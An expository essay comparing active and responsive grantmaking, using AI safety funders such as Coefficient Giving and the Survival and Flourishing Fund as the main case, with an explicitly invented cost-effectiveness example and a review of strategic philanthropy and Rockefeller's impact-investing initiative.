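# Active and Responsive Grantmaking in Building a New Research Field

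## What active and responsive grantmaking are

A grant is money that a foundation, government agency or private donor gives to a person or organization for some purpose, without asking for repayment. Grants pay for much of scientific research, and a field too new to have customers or university departments may depend on them almost entirely. Funders find work to pay for in two ways. In responsive grantmaking, a funder chooses among proposals that others have conceived and submitted. For example, a university researcher designs a study of how often a certain kind of software fails and sends the proposal to a foundation, whose staff read it, question the researcher and approve it. In active grantmaking, a funder decides what work or organization should exist, then finds someone to do the work or creates an organization to do it. For example, a foundation's staff conclude that nobody inspects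 such software independently and that somebody should. They write a plan for an inspection organization, with a budget and a first year's work, and start looking for a person to run it.

A grantmaker, whom many foundations call a program officer, is the staff member who investigates, shapes and recommends grants. Grantmakers can wait for applications or invite them through a request for proposals (RFP), a public call in which the funder names the topics and applicants design the projects. A grant is either restricted to one specified project or unrestricted, which lets the recipient spend it on anything within its mission.

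### The spectrum from passive to active

Few funders are only active or only responsive. In 2013 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was setting up a new grantmaking project and described the range in GiveWell's *Challenges of passive funding*, which uses "passive" to mean responsive. A passive funder reviews other people's plans and picks among them, while an active funder helps to develop a strategy, or leads it, and finds partners to carry it out. Karnofsky's instinct was to be as passive as feasible. He reasoned that a good organization usually knows its field better than a funder does, and that a project should go better when the people running it believe in the plan than when they are carrying out a funder's wishes.

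Conversations with large funders and GiveWell's trouble finding finished proposals to choose from complicated that preference. The Gates Foundation had played an integral part in creating many organizations that it later funded heavily, including the vaccine alliance GAVI. Cynthia Lewis, who worked on the foundation's tobacco program, told GiveWell that a program officer at another foundation had largely recruited the team of an anti-tobacco organization. Yet Lewis described much of her own work as hands-off support for strong organizations.

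In *Key Questions about Philanthropy, Part 1*, Karnofsky (2015) placed Ashoka and the Skoll Foundation, which consider proposals from "social entrepreneurs" in many areas and back the strongest, near the passive end of the range. At the active end he placed the Kaiser Family Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts, which appeared to have begun as grantmakers and then turned to running their own programs. Most large funders are somewhere in between. They mix restricted and unrestricted funding, build up expertise, pitch ideas to possible grantees, and then check in occasionally without joining the daily work.

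Karnofsky's provisional rule was that a funder should be active where it can offer something besides money that its grantees lack. One such case is choosing the problem, because most nonprofits have a particular problem built into their mission and can't give neutral advice about which one matters most. Another is noticing gaps, which are projects or organizations that the funder believes a field needs but that nobody is running or proposing. A funder that knows all the organizations in a field and has the money to start another may be well placed to see these gaps. A funder may also spot a structural weakness in a grantee, as the Sandler Foundation did when it helped the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a Washington policy group, improve its communications. It can also keep asking a group that has planned for a flat budget what it would do with far more money.

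Outside such cases, Karnofsky wanted his project to act like a board member and leave management to the grantee. He saw that this rule could go wrong if a funder mistook a plain disagreement, in which the grantee probably knows better, for a weakness it could help with. He also suspected that many organizations want money badly enough to give in to a funder against their own interests.

Joel Orosz's *Choosing a Grantmaking Style* instead divides the range into four types of foundation. A passive foundation makes isolated grants from whatever proposals arrive, while a proactive one clusters its grants around a theme but stays open to requests. A prescriptive foundation designs its own initiatives and leaves little room for outside ideas, and a peremptory one picks grantees to fit its own vision and ignores unsolicited requests. Peter Laugharn, writing in Alliance magazine as head of the Firelight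 Foundation, warned that an overly proactive funder in effect turns its grantees into contractors. Firelight supported children affected by AIDS in Africa, and most of its grant money went to community groups on the principle that they knew best what would help. When it wanted to influence governments and large aid bodies, it did more to shape what its partners studied. Laugharn thought most foundations were similarly responsive for some purposes and active for others.

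### AI safety and its largest funder

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. A central worry is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers did not intend. If the system is capable enough, people may find it hard to correct or stop. Some researchers in the field work on training methods, tests for dangerous behavior, or ways to read what happens inside a model. Others work on laws and standards, security against theft and hacking, or training newcomers. AI companies employ many of these people, and grants support many of those who work elsewhere. Donors gave around $9 million to the field in 2017, and one funder alone gave over $400 million in 2025, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career guide from August 2026.

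That funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It grew out of Karnofsky's project, which began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Tuna and Moskovitz still supply most of the money. Coefficient Giving (2025) says it began working on AI safety in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, and that its new name is part of a plan to serve many more donors.

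Its AI spending has roughly doubled and then, on current plans, nearly tripled. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from September 2026, gives these commitments for technical AI safety, security and field building (funding the people, institutions, knowledge and connections that let a body of work sustain itself):

| Year | Committed |
|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million |
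| 2025 | $351 million |
| 2026 | on track for over $1 billion |

In August 2026 alone, Coefficient committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Some published totals for 2025 are higher because they cover more kinds of grant. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a platform for public funding proposals, gives a total of $409 million, the sum of two of Coefficient's public grant lists. By either count, Coefficient was by far the largest funder that year. The next largest in the bulletin, Longview Philanthropy, gave about $60 million.

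By May 2026 Coefficient's AI teams were making three kinds of grant:

- They funded proposals that came in through an RFP or by some other route, often after the grantmaker had steered and reshaped them.
- They renewed the funding of past grantees, with particular attention to making the best performers much bigger. Coefficient Giving cites a $68 million renewal over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks and measures AI progress, more than double its support over the previous four.
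- They created new grantees, which meant identifying a gap, searching for a founder and helping the new project start quickly.

The teams had shifted their effort toward creating grantees because they had received no good applications to fill some important gaps, and they had closed an RFP to free up staff. In September they added a public call for founders, Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026).

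Staff time is a constraint because creating a grantee takes far more of it per dollar than approving a proposal or a renewal. A quick, low-confidence estimate for March 2026 is that 30 to 60 people worldwide worked full-time on investigating and recommending AI safety grants, or 70 to 90 including program leaders, advisers and people in neighboring roles. By November, Manifund counted 43 grant staff on Coefficient's AI-focused teams alone, so the number of full-time grant investigators is now probably 60 or more.

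Laugharn, by contrast, had argued in Alliance magazine that very large foundations can hardly pay out their money in a truly responsive way without huge staffs. The size of the grants probably explains the difference. A foundation that would otherwise fund hundreds of village groups saves work by designing a few big programs. But for Coefficient, reading a competent application for several million dollars is much less work than inventing an organization and persuading someone to leave a job to lead it.

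### The decisions that "active" bundles together

A funder can keep or hand over several decisions separately, and "active" blurs them. Somebody picks the problem and the method of attacking it. Somebody picks the people, and the organizational form they will work in, such as a university lab, a new nonprofit or a set of teams under contract. Then, once work is under way, somebody has the authority to change course. The funder always decides whom to pay, so for people the useful question is whether it selects from those who came forward or goes out and finds someone. Five common arrangements divide the decisions like this:

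| Arrangement | Problem | Method | People | Organizational form | Later changes of course |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open call | Applicant | Applicant | Come forward | Applicant | Grantee, within the grant's terms |
| Topical RFP | Funder | Applicant | Come forward | Mostly applicant | Grantee, within the grant's terms |
| Inbound proposal, reshaped | Applicant | Shared | Come forward; funder may suggest hires | Mostly applicant | Grantee, sometimes subject to milestones |
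| Recruited founder with free rein | Funder | Founder | Funder finds the founder, who hires the rest | Funder | Founder |
| Managed program | Funder | Funder sets the design, teams fill it in | Funder selects the teams | Funder | Funder |

In a topical request for proposals (RFP), the funder chooses the problem and applicants decide most of the rest. Open Philanthropy's 2025 *Request for Proposals* for technical AI safety research, for example, grouped research areas under five headings, including adversarial machine learning and model transparency, and applicants devised the projects. Applicants have less freedom when the funder defines the topics more narrowly. The Center for Effective Philanthropy's *The Art Of Philanthropy* (2018) calls funding prescriptive when a foundation relies on its own expertise and has the most say in what a proposal contains, and notes that foundations sometimes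 do this unintentionally.

A proposal that the grantmaker has reshaped is the hardest to classify as active or responsive. In Open Philanthropy's standard process, an investigator spent one to three months developing the proposal with the applicant, going over activities, budget and desired outcomes. A grantmaker might ask for one line of work to grow and another to shrink, or suggest a hire the applicant had not considered. The grantmaker might also make the second half of the money depend on results, or offer to fund the same team for a different project. The applicant is formally free to refuse any of this, but 80,000 Hours warns that applicants may go to great lengths to satisfy a suggestion the grantmaker doesn't feel strongly about, which is the danger Karnofsky had in mind.

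In one of the guide's examples, Julian Hazell, then a grantmaker at Coefficient, suggested that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, start a fellowship in practical policy skills. The institute had already considered the idea, and Hazell's advice and the grant led it to go ahead. I doubt we can say clearly which side chose the method.

When a funder recruits a founder, it decides that an organization should exist, what problem it should work on and who should lead it, and then steps back. If the grant is unrestricted, the founder may drop the original plan in the second year. In a managed program, the funder stays involved throughout. At DARPA, the US defense research agency, a program manager with technical expertise designs the program, selects its teams and can redirect or end their work. Both arrangements count as active grantmaking, yet the recruited founder may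 have more day-to-day freedom than a researcher who holds a restricted grant for a self-designed project. The complaint that funders meddle therefore applies only to the managed program, while the complaint that they misjudge what a field needs applies to both.

### Who holds the money and who judges

Whether a funder is active or responsive is a separate question from how many funders a field has, though people often confuse the two. A sole funder could be responsive if it held an open call every year and chose only among the proposals it received. Researchers would depend heavily on its taste, but the ideas would still come from them.

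Small funders can be very active. Manifund expects Macroscopic and the Astralis Foundation each to give around $100 million in 2026, about a tenth of Coefficient's total. Macroscopic finds most of its grants through its own research and leaves most proposals unanswered, and Astralis takes no unsolicited requests. The two did invite applications in Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, but they set the topic themselves, offering about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is somewhat smaller, relies on applications, and its main 2026 round recommended about $63 million across 115 grants.

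When a field has only one funder, a single mistaken refusal can end a project, no matter who thought of it. The risk with active funders is different, and it is that the field comes to reflect their view of what is missing. Having several active funders reduces this risk only if they form their views independently.

Whether a funder relies on expert judgment is also separate from whether it is active or responsive. A panel of specialists that ranks submitted proposals is expert and responsive, while a rich donor who founds an institute in a subject he has never studied is active but not expert. Open Philanthropy chose to rely heavily on program officers who were experts in their areas. Under a rule it described in 2017, Karnofsky and Tuna had to understand and support the case for at least half of each officer's grantmaking, which left the officer more latitude with the rest. Such a rule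 works the same way whether an applicant or the officer came up with the idea for a grant. On Lightcone Commons, a platform where many donors can defer to a shared group of evaluators, the evaluators do both responsive and active work, because they vet applications and also look for grants that nobody has applied for.

Whether a funder should be active depends partly on its expertise. Karnofsky noted that what a funder can offer beyond money depends on the knowledge and staff it has built up. A funder that knows less than its applicants can add little to their choice of method, but it may still see a gap between organizations that none of them would notice from the inside.

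## The argument for letting a funder design part of a young field

A funder can spend months planning an organization and looking for someone to lead it while people with plans of their own wait for an answer. The argument for doing so anyway has four premises:

1. A young field has gaps for which no good proposal arrives.
2. A funder with a view of the whole field sees those gaps better than applicants do.
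3. The funder can find capable people to fill them.
4. Filling them does more good than spending the same staff time and money on inbound proposals.

The argument fails if any one of these is false. For example, a foundation may be right that nobody inspects a certain kind of software, but search for a year without finding anyone to run an inspection body. Or it may find someone but do less good than if its staff had spent the year answering applications.

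### Why good proposals fail to arrive

When GiveWell asked major charities and foundations for the best unfunded projects, it learned that finished proposals are scarce. GAVI and the global health group PATH wanted unrestricted money so that they could act on opportunities as they came up. GAIN, a nutrition charity, and the Micronutrient Initiative listed many possible projects in broad terms and asked which ones GiveWell liked. None of them had a detailed write-up ready. Every project proposal GiveWell had seen from a large organization was written for a particular funder, and charities seemed to work out the details with that funder. The Wellcome Trust, a large British funder of medical research, made it clear that there are rarely fully planned projects waiting for funding.

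A detailed plan takes a lot of work and has no use unless a funder wants it, so charities have good reason to wait for a sign of interest before writing one. GiveWell couldn't judge a project without a detailed plan, but asking for one already showed interest. When a reader suggested a contest with prize money, Karnofsky answered that it is hard to get nonprofits to write in enough detail, and that proposals often rest on assumptions that only someone who knows the subject can assess.

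Sometimes a sign of interest from a funder was enough to produce a project. After GiveWell published a post on meta-research, the study of how research is done and how to improve it, a professor offered to propose a new group in that area. He had long wanted to write the proposal but knew of no funder likely to read it. GiveWell's interest also influenced Dario Amodei, then an academic scientist and now Anthropic's chief executive, although it had promised him no money. That interest played a part in the creation of Vannevar, a group of scientists who wanted to make research more efficient and collaborative.

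Firms depend less than nonprofits on guessing what a funder wants. A business may need investors to get started, but its income comes from customers. A founder whom every investor turns down can sometimes start small, sell something and come back with better evidence. A nonprofit's funders provide the starting money and also ultimately judge whether the project succeeded. The people it helps usually pay nothing, so their approval can't keep it running. People choosing which nonprofit projects to start are therefore largely predicting what major funders will pay for.

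This history supports the premise that proposals fail to arrive, but it only partly supports having the funder design anything. The professor already had a plan and needed someone to read it, so a blog post was enough. Karnofsky thought that a stock of ready proposals might also build up if funders published the ones they rejected. A funder has to design the work only when nobody else has a plan, or when the people who could carry one out won't leave their jobs unless someone encourages them to.

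AI safety may have more gaps of this harder kind. In late 2025, Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient Giving's AI governance and policy team, wrote in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that several areas had drawn no promising applications. These included policy work in important countries that the field had neglected, software to stop thieves from copying a company's AI models, ways for companies and countries to de-escalate a crisis, and technology for checking that countries obey an AI treaty.

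He also wanted a stronger system for reporting AI incidents. Open Philanthropy had listed an incident-tracking database in its AI governance RFP as something it might fund, but announcing that interest apparently wasn't enough. Yet in the same RFP, Open Philanthropy discouraged proposals for new organizations with broad aims and said it preferred research projects tied to established institutions. It typically started new grantees at $200,000 to $2 million a year. Someone who wanted to build a large independent auditor of AI companies could reasonably have concluded that there was no point in applying. Some proposals may therefore have been missing because of how the funder wrote its call.

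### Who can see what a field lacks

To find gaps, Karnofsky's team studied successful, well-funded causes and listed the kinds of organization they contained and the ways nonprofits influence policy. It could then compare a newer field with this list to see what was missing. An applicant who has spent ten years inside one research group probably has no such list. Karnofsky also suspected that people who like devising strategies are drawn to foundations, because foundations decide which strategies get money. Comparing a new field with established ones assumes, however, that they need roughly the same parts.

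In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) argued against central planning of whole economies, and his argument gives a general reason to doubt that anyone at the center can see what is needed. The knowledge a planner would need, he wrote, is always scattered among many people in incomplete and often contradictory bits, and much of it concerns particular circumstances of time and place. A shipper, for example, makes a living by knowing which cargo steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent by knowing of opportunities that will soon pass. A planner can't collect such knowledge as statistics, because statistics leave out differences that matter to the decision. Hayek concluded that the planner has to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

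Research fields are full of this kind of knowledge. A doctoral student may know that a popular dataset has many errors, that a method failed last month in three labs that won't publish the failure, or that a gifted engineer next door is bored. A proposal carries some of that knowledge to the funder. A funder that designs an organization before anyone has proposed it has to do without that knowledge or go out and ask for it.

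Hayek conceded that a body of well-chosen experts may be best placed to command all available scientific knowledge, although somebody then has to choose the experts. His argument is therefore weaker against a funder that decides which technical problem matters than against one that decides how a team should spend its second year.

The argument is also hard to apply to grants because they have no market prices. In Hayek's account, people on the spot also need to know how their work fits with everyone else's, and they learn this from prices. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of users economize without knowing the cause. A researcher in a crowded area may get no warning until the rejections come, and no rising price shows that a field lacks an organization it needs. A funder who looks across the field and announces what it lacks uses judgment to do a little of what prices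 do in a market. This is a poor substitute, since it conveys one office's opinion instead of the combined choices of many buyers. But it is some reason to let the funder name the problem and leave the method to whoever takes it on.

A funder that plans ten organizations can also build the same mistake into all of them, whereas ten research groups that each choose their own problem will probably make different mistakes. Expertise doesn't remove this risk. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger wrote that he had begun each of the last few years half expecting AI progress to slow down, and that people who predicted rapid progress had been much more accurate than he was. He had also doubted at first that work on AI risk was as important as his colleagues thought. Coefficient protects itself by spreading its funding rather than relying on a single theory of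 change (a stated chain of steps from the funded work to the intended result) for AI. This helps more against mistakes its staff know they might be making than against possibilities none of them has thought of.

Grantees could point out such mistakes, but many may defer to the funder, as Karnofsky feared. A founder who wants the grant will be tempted to praise a plan they doubt, and the funder may take the praise as confirmation. Karnofsky thought a funder trying to fix a grantee's weakness should put the organization in touch with qualified advisers and leave tactics to the grantee.

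Like Laugharn, Berger worried about turning grantees into contractors, which he called the "strategic funder" trap. He usually guards against it by asking only whether a grant will do enough good per dollar, whatever strategy it follows. This keeps a funder open to grantees who understand their own situation better than the funder does. Designing organizations works against this openness, because the staff member takes ownership of a problem and naturally becomes attached to a particular answer.

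Defenders of active funding have two good replies. One is that a funder who designs projects can recover much of the scattered knowledge by changing the plan. According to *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, the founder's strengths and strategic views partly shape the organizations that Muehlhauser's team starts. Hayek's objection then applies mainly to the choice of problem and to any parts of the plan the funder insists on.

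The other reply is that a funder gathers some knowledge that applicants lack. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Muehlhauser, who posts as lukeprog, wrote that Coefficient's staff had learned from ten years of watching what their grants achieved, and that they had private information about grantees and their results. An applicant who wants to train AI auditors may not know that two other groups have the same plan, or that a similar program quietly failed, but the funder may. People outside Coefficient can't check how good this information is, though, and other funders can't act on it unless Coefficient shares it. One commenter suggested that Coefficient share it with the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF).

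### A worked example: staff hours and dollars

A funder that has seen a real gap still needs someone to fill it. Muehlhauser acknowledged that a shortage of founders also limited his team, but he thought spending more staff time on the search would turn up more of them. Much of the team's success had come from people outside its networks. Buhl, a commenter who had done some work at an incubator for new organizations, was less hopeful. In Buhl's experience, founding one organization oneself was usually more effective than getting other people to found two, because a vision is hard to pass on and most people with enough talent are already doing something at least as good.

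A funder can represent the difficulty of finding a founder as a probability. **All the numbers in this example are invented.** A funder has 400 hours of staff time. It can use them to investigate and make ten inbound grants of $1 million each, or to try to start one new organization that would receive $10 million. It has a 0.4 chance of finding a suitable founder, and if it doesn't find one, it keeps the money.

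The counterfactual share is the portion of the funded work that would not have happened without the grant. It is only 0.3 for the inbound proposals, because other funders would have paid for much of that work, and 0.8 for the new organization. If good inbound work is valued at 1 per dollar, the new organization's work is valued at 0.5, since the organization has to hire a team and may never become very good.

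| | Ten inbound grants | One new organization |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time | 400 hours | 400 hours |
| Chance that the money goes out | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Expected spending | $10 million | $4 million |
| Counterfactual share | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Value of the work per dollar | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Expected impact | 10 × 0.3 × 1.0 = 3.0 million | 4 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.6 million |
| Impact per staff hour | 7,500 | 4,000 |
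| Impact per dollar spent | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The inbound grants do better per hour of staff time (3.0 against 1.6), and the new organization does better per dollar (0.4 against 0.3). A funder should therefore make the inbound grants if it has plenty of money but few staff, and attempt the organization if the reverse is true. For the organization to match the inbound grants per hour, the funder would need a 0.75 chance of finding someone to found it.

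The example has so far ignored what the founder would otherwise have done. Suppose the founder leaves a job that would have produced impact worth 1 million over the same period. A successful launch is then worth 3 million instead of 4 million, and the expected impact falls from 1.6 to 1.2 million. That is 0.3 per dollar, so the new organization no longer has any advantage on money. On staff time, even a search that was certain to succeed would now only tie. Inbound applicants give up other work too, but they have already decided that the change is worth making, whereas a recruiter looks for people who are doing well where they are. Coefficient Giving, for example, hopes to find founders among the staff of leading AI companies. Some of them may be doing useful safety work there. Others may be doing work that Coefficient would be glad to see them leave, so their departure would lose no impact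 or even add some.

Other changes favor the new organization. With the founder's old job again left out, it would tie per hour if it could use $18.75 million as effectively as $10 million, since planning a larger organization may not take many more hours. Coefficient's grants to new organizations can be very large. By September 2026 it had approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organization led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving that works on preventing AI misalignment.

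Later grants could also close the gap. Berger wrote that new grantees can make up for the extra labor with greater capacity and impact later. In the example, renewals would have to add about 3.5 million of impact for each organization founded, while taking almost no more staff time. This is possible, but inbound grants can grow in the same way. Berger's own example of an early bet that succeeded was MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. Some students had come up with the idea themselves, and it was their side project when it received $250,000 in 2019. It now takes around 100 people at a time.

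Inbound proposals may also get worse as a funder approves more of them. If the next ten were half as valuable per dollar as the first ten, their impact would be 1.5 million, slightly less than the new organization's 1.6 million. A funder can therefore be right to spend its remaining hours on design even if it believes its best inbound grants are better than anything it could design.

Funders also can't decide once and for all whether to save staff time or money, because which one is scarcer changes. For several years, grantmakers in AI alignment had money left over after funding everything they found promising. In 2023, *Alignment grantmaking is funding limited right now* reported, mostly from word of mouth, that money had become scarce within a month or two. By September 2026 this had reversed again, at least for Coefficient Giving, which named staff time as its main constraint.

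### The closed AI governance call and the dispute over it

Coefficient made this choice when it closed its AI governance RFP on January 25, 2026. The RFP had invited short expressions of interest in six areas, from international agreements to technical tools for enforcing rules. Anyone could apply, and someone who already had a plan could do so in about an hour. Coefficient was pleased with the resulting grants but wanted its staff to spend more time finding and filling critical gaps themselves. It expected to open more such calls but had not decided when.

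On the invented numbers, that decision looks like a mistake, because Coefficient had plenty of money but too few staff, and inbound grants are the better choice when staff time is scarce. The decision makes sense if the remaining applications were weak, if the new organizations could become very large, or if Coefficient was good at finding founders. Berger gave a version of the second reason in his letter, writing that many of Coefficient's best grants had required it to recruit a founder or effectively incubate the organization, and that these grants had far exceeded its minimum standard. He expected some drawbacks at first and warned that AI giving might not rise much in 2026, but it was on course nearly to triple.

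Coefficient had too few people to examine proposals, so it was already rejecting plausibly good ones or leaving them to wait. Closing the call further disadvantaged applicants by removing one way to seek funding. Meanwhile, its technical AI safety team had done well with a call for proposals, which helped raise that team's giving from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. In March 2026, Berger expected some teams to concentrate on inbound opportunities and existing grantees, and others on starting new organizations.

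In a post that May, Muehlhauser asked more people to become grantmakers. The most popular reply came from the blogger Scott Alexander, who named five organizations, among them the AI testing group METR and MATS, that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million. He didn't see why money should sit in an account for lack of staff when it could go to them. He pointed out that SFF hires people for a month or two, sometimes including him, and directs millions of dollars based on their common-sense judgment that a group seems good and short of money. He argued that if this works, Coefficient should be able to do it too, and if it doesn't, SFF is doing harm and should stop.

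Muehlhauser answered that an organization can be doing well and have room for more money, yet reasonably get none from Coefficient for now. It may be trying to depend less on Coefficient, whose money is easier to get than other people's. Its next project may be worth doing but offer a lower return than Coefficient requires. Its needs may have grown since the last grant, and Coefficient can't recheck every grantee every few months. Or it may be waiting in the queue. He also had discouraging information about some of the groups SFF funded. Above all, he expected his new hires to spend most of their time on strategy and active grantmaking, which take much more time and knowledge than responding to applications, as SFF does.

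Part of this answer supports Alexander's point. If good organizations are waiting because nobody has time to evaluate them, every hour spent designing a new one makes them wait longer. Muehlhauser's best defense is the minimum return that grants must meet. If Coefficient can create organizations that do more good than another $10 million for METR would, METR should wait for that money or get it elsewhere. Another commenter noted that almost all of Alexander's five organizations had already received Coefficient money, most of them within the past year, so the dispute was mainly about giving them more.

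The two funders' staffing fits this account. Manifund estimated in mid-2026 that Coefficient had 70 people working on AI safety and SFF had 8. Dividing its estimates of their 2025 grants by these staff counts gives about $5.7 million per person at Coefficient and $4.4 million at SFF. The difference in the number of grants per person is much larger, with roughly 3 at Coefficient and 11 at SFF. These figures are rough because Coefficient was hiring fast and the SFF count may leave out temporary evaluators. They suggest that SFF's quick method moves a comparable amount of money per person through many smaller grants, but they don't measure whose money did more good.

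Buhl asked in the thread why Coefficient didn't investigate less carefully. Hazell, who had by then left Coefficient, replied that AI safety funders were already doing so. By September Coefficient Giving had shortened its investigations, and a typical grant needed active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Inbound grants therefore take fewer hours, which strengthens the case for them unless designing organizations now takes less time too.

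Marcus Abramovitch, another commenter, questioned whether the field needed more grantmakers at all. He estimated that about 1,400 people worked on AI safety and 50 made grants, or one grantmaker for every 28 people, and many of the 1,400 worked for companies or governments and needed no grants. He suggested that if money was plentiful and projects were scarce, perhaps grantmakers should run projects instead. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the better comparison was with everyone who could work on AI safety if somebody funded them. This reply would be strong if active grantmaking reliably brought such people into the field.

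In July Aaron Scher wrote in the thread that he had seen no evidence to justify confidence that it did. He had found most field building very hard, and he wondered whether the money should go to more ordinary forms of it. Muehlhauser had reported "strong success" with creating new grantees, but he didn't say how many searches had ended with no founder or how many hours they took, which are the figures needed to replace the invented 0.4 and 400.

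## Strategic philanthropy and emergent strategy

A funder that designs an organization is predicting that certain people doing certain work will give a field what it lacks. Foundations have argued for decades about how far to trust such predictions, mostly in work on schools, health and poverty. Supporters of strategic philanthropy want a funder to choose a clear goal and use evidence to plan how to reach it. Supporters of emergent strategy think nobody can know enough about many problems beforehand, so the funder should keep the goal and develop the plan along the way.

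### What makes philanthropy strategic

In *Strategic Philanthropy and its Discontents* (2015), Paul Brest, a former president of the Hewlett Foundation, sets out three conditions for strategic philanthropy: donors have clearly defined goals, they or their grantees (or both) find and follow evidence-based strategies, and both sides monitor progress so that they can correct course. The choice of goal depends on the donor's values. Strategy begins once the goal is chosen, and Brest compares it to a pilot's flight plan.

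Brest also asks funders for an "expected return mindset", which means weighing a grant's possible benefit and its chance of success against its cost. The worked example in the previous section is a calculation of this kind, though Brest thinks funders can often make only a rough judgment. Hewlett and other foundations had backed two failed climate efforts, for a cap on US emissions and a global agreement at Copenhagen. James Wilsdon, a British professor, told Brest he was shocked that they had spent half a billion dollars on something with at best a 5 to 10 percent chance. On those figures, and assuming success was impossible without the money, the bet was a good one if success was worth more than $5 billion to $10 billion. Brest applies the same test to planning and evaluation, which also cost money. He thinks a funder should pay for them only if the results are likely to change what somebody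 does.

The three conditions don't require the funder to write the strategy, so "strategic" and "active" describe different things. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund spent years getting the US Supreme Court used to desegregating graduate and professional schools before it challenged segregation in elementary schools in *Brown v. Board of Education*. Its lawyers devised that strategy, so the foundations that paid for it were strategic without designing it. A donor who founds an institute on a whim is active without being strategic. Hewlett was both when it set out to reduce pollution from heavy construction equipment. No organization had this as a major goal, so Hewlett paid separate groups for expertise in technology, health and federal regulation and coordinated their work.

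In *Grants Can Create Dysfunction at Charities*, Brest and Harvey warn that confusion about whose strategy comes first, the funder's or the grantee's, itself threatens results. Brest doesn't think anyone can say in general whether funders or grantees are better strategists.

### Simple, complicated and complex problems

In 2014 three consultants who had helped many funders adopt strategic philanthropy wrote that its results had often disappointed them. John Kania, Mark Kramer and Patty Russell argued in *Strategic Philanthropy for a Complex World*, an article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, that its tools suit only some problems. They borrowed a distinction from the complexity theorist David Snowden:

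- A simple problem has a known formula. Building a hospital is hard, but a competent builder can predict the cost, the schedule and the result.
- A complicated problem has no formula yet, but each attempt builds on the last, and a solution that works once will work again. Developing a vaccine is the standard example.
- A complex problem depends on many factors that keep changing one another. The health of a population depends on medical care, income, diet, family and even the weather, so a program that worked in one town may fail in the next.

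Complicated and complex problems differ in whether experience carries over from one attempt to the next. Both can be hard, and developing a vaccine, which is a complicated problem, can take decades. A funder working on a complicated problem can start with a bad plan and improve it by trying again, but a second attempt at a complex problem takes place under new conditions, partly because other people have reacted to the first. Kania, Kramer and Russell thought foundations often moved from one kind of problem to the other without noticing, for instance by going from training teachers to raising achievement across a whole school system.

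For complex problems, they recommended three practices. Co-creating strategy means planning with the other organizations whose decisions will affect the result, including those that receive no grants. Working with attractors means looking for people, ideas, events or sources of money that are already pulling things in some direction, then strengthening the helpful ones and weakening the harmful ones. Improving system fitness means helping everyone involved find, share and adapt solutions, instead of paying for one solution. Michael Bloomberg's foundation took this third approach when it gave $6 million a year to C-40, a network of big-city mayors working on climate change. The network's staff helped the cities learn from one another.

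The funder still needs a firm goal. John Cawley of the McConnell Foundation in Canada compared emergent strategy to traveling with a compass instead of a map, because a map requires somebody to have crossed the country before.

### The Rockefeller Foundation and impact investing

The article's main case is the development of impact investing as a field. Impact investors want to do social or environmental good and also get their money back, usually with a profit. In 2007, when few of them were working together, the Rockefeller Foundation invited leading figures to its conference center in Bellagio, Italy, where they coined the term "impact investing". A second meeting in 2008 produced a common framework. The foundation then set up the Global Impact Investing Network to carry on the work after its own support ended. The foundation's staff spent much more time working with about 100 allied organizations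 than making grants.

In the first two years, 70 percent of the spending went to intermediaries, which connect investors with businesses and projects. Later, 75 percent went to research, advocacy and shared platforms. Staff had hoped to attract large institutional investors but turned to wealthy families, who were more willing to experiment. In 2010, staff began to work on government policy.

Kania, Kramer and Russell reported that a $42 million initiative had been followed by $6 billion of new investment in four years. They tied three-quarters of it directly to Rockefeller's efforts, a return of about a hundred to one. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. Jackson and Harji (2012), in *Unlocking Capital, Activating a Movement*, evaluated the initiative with a grant from the foundation. They give the approved budget as $38 million, as does the Rockefeller Foundation's *Zero Gap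 Fund State of the Portfolio 2023 Final Report* (2024). Their figure of nearly $6 billion is the total of 20 funds and deals, which they also sorted by how much the initiative had to do with them. Adding up the amounts gives this:

| | Number | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All listed funds and deals | 20 | $5.85 billion | 100% |
| Some link to the initiative | 14 | $3.99 billion | 68% |
| Initiative "especially influential" | 5 | about $0.95 billion | 16% |

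The three-quarters claim is therefore plausible only if any link counts, and the links included relationships and research as well as grants. Of the $0.95 billion, $875 million was money a US government agency expected its own commitments to attract. The full list also includes a $1 billion vaccine bond program from 2006, before the initiative existed. Jackson and Harji themselves wrote that others had taken the lead in raising capital.

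They gave the foundation much more credit for defining the field and setting up its first institutions. Sixty of the 108 people they interviewed were grantees (50) or foundation staff (10), who had reason to be generous, but anyone can check that the name caught on and that the network exists. It was harder to tell whether the investments improved poor people's lives, because the field had many measures but still had little data.

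In this case, emergent strategy differs less from Brest's version of strategic philanthropy than the article suggests. Rockefeller had no formal theory of change, so the evaluators built one from its documents. But it had written down the outcomes it wanted, and in 2010 its staff added indicators with targets for 2011 and 2020. This comes close to meeting Brest's three conditions. The initiative was also thoroughly active, which suggests that a funder can follow an emergent strategy while hardly waiting for proposals. The foundation decided that a field should exist, brought the field's leaders together and created its central organization.

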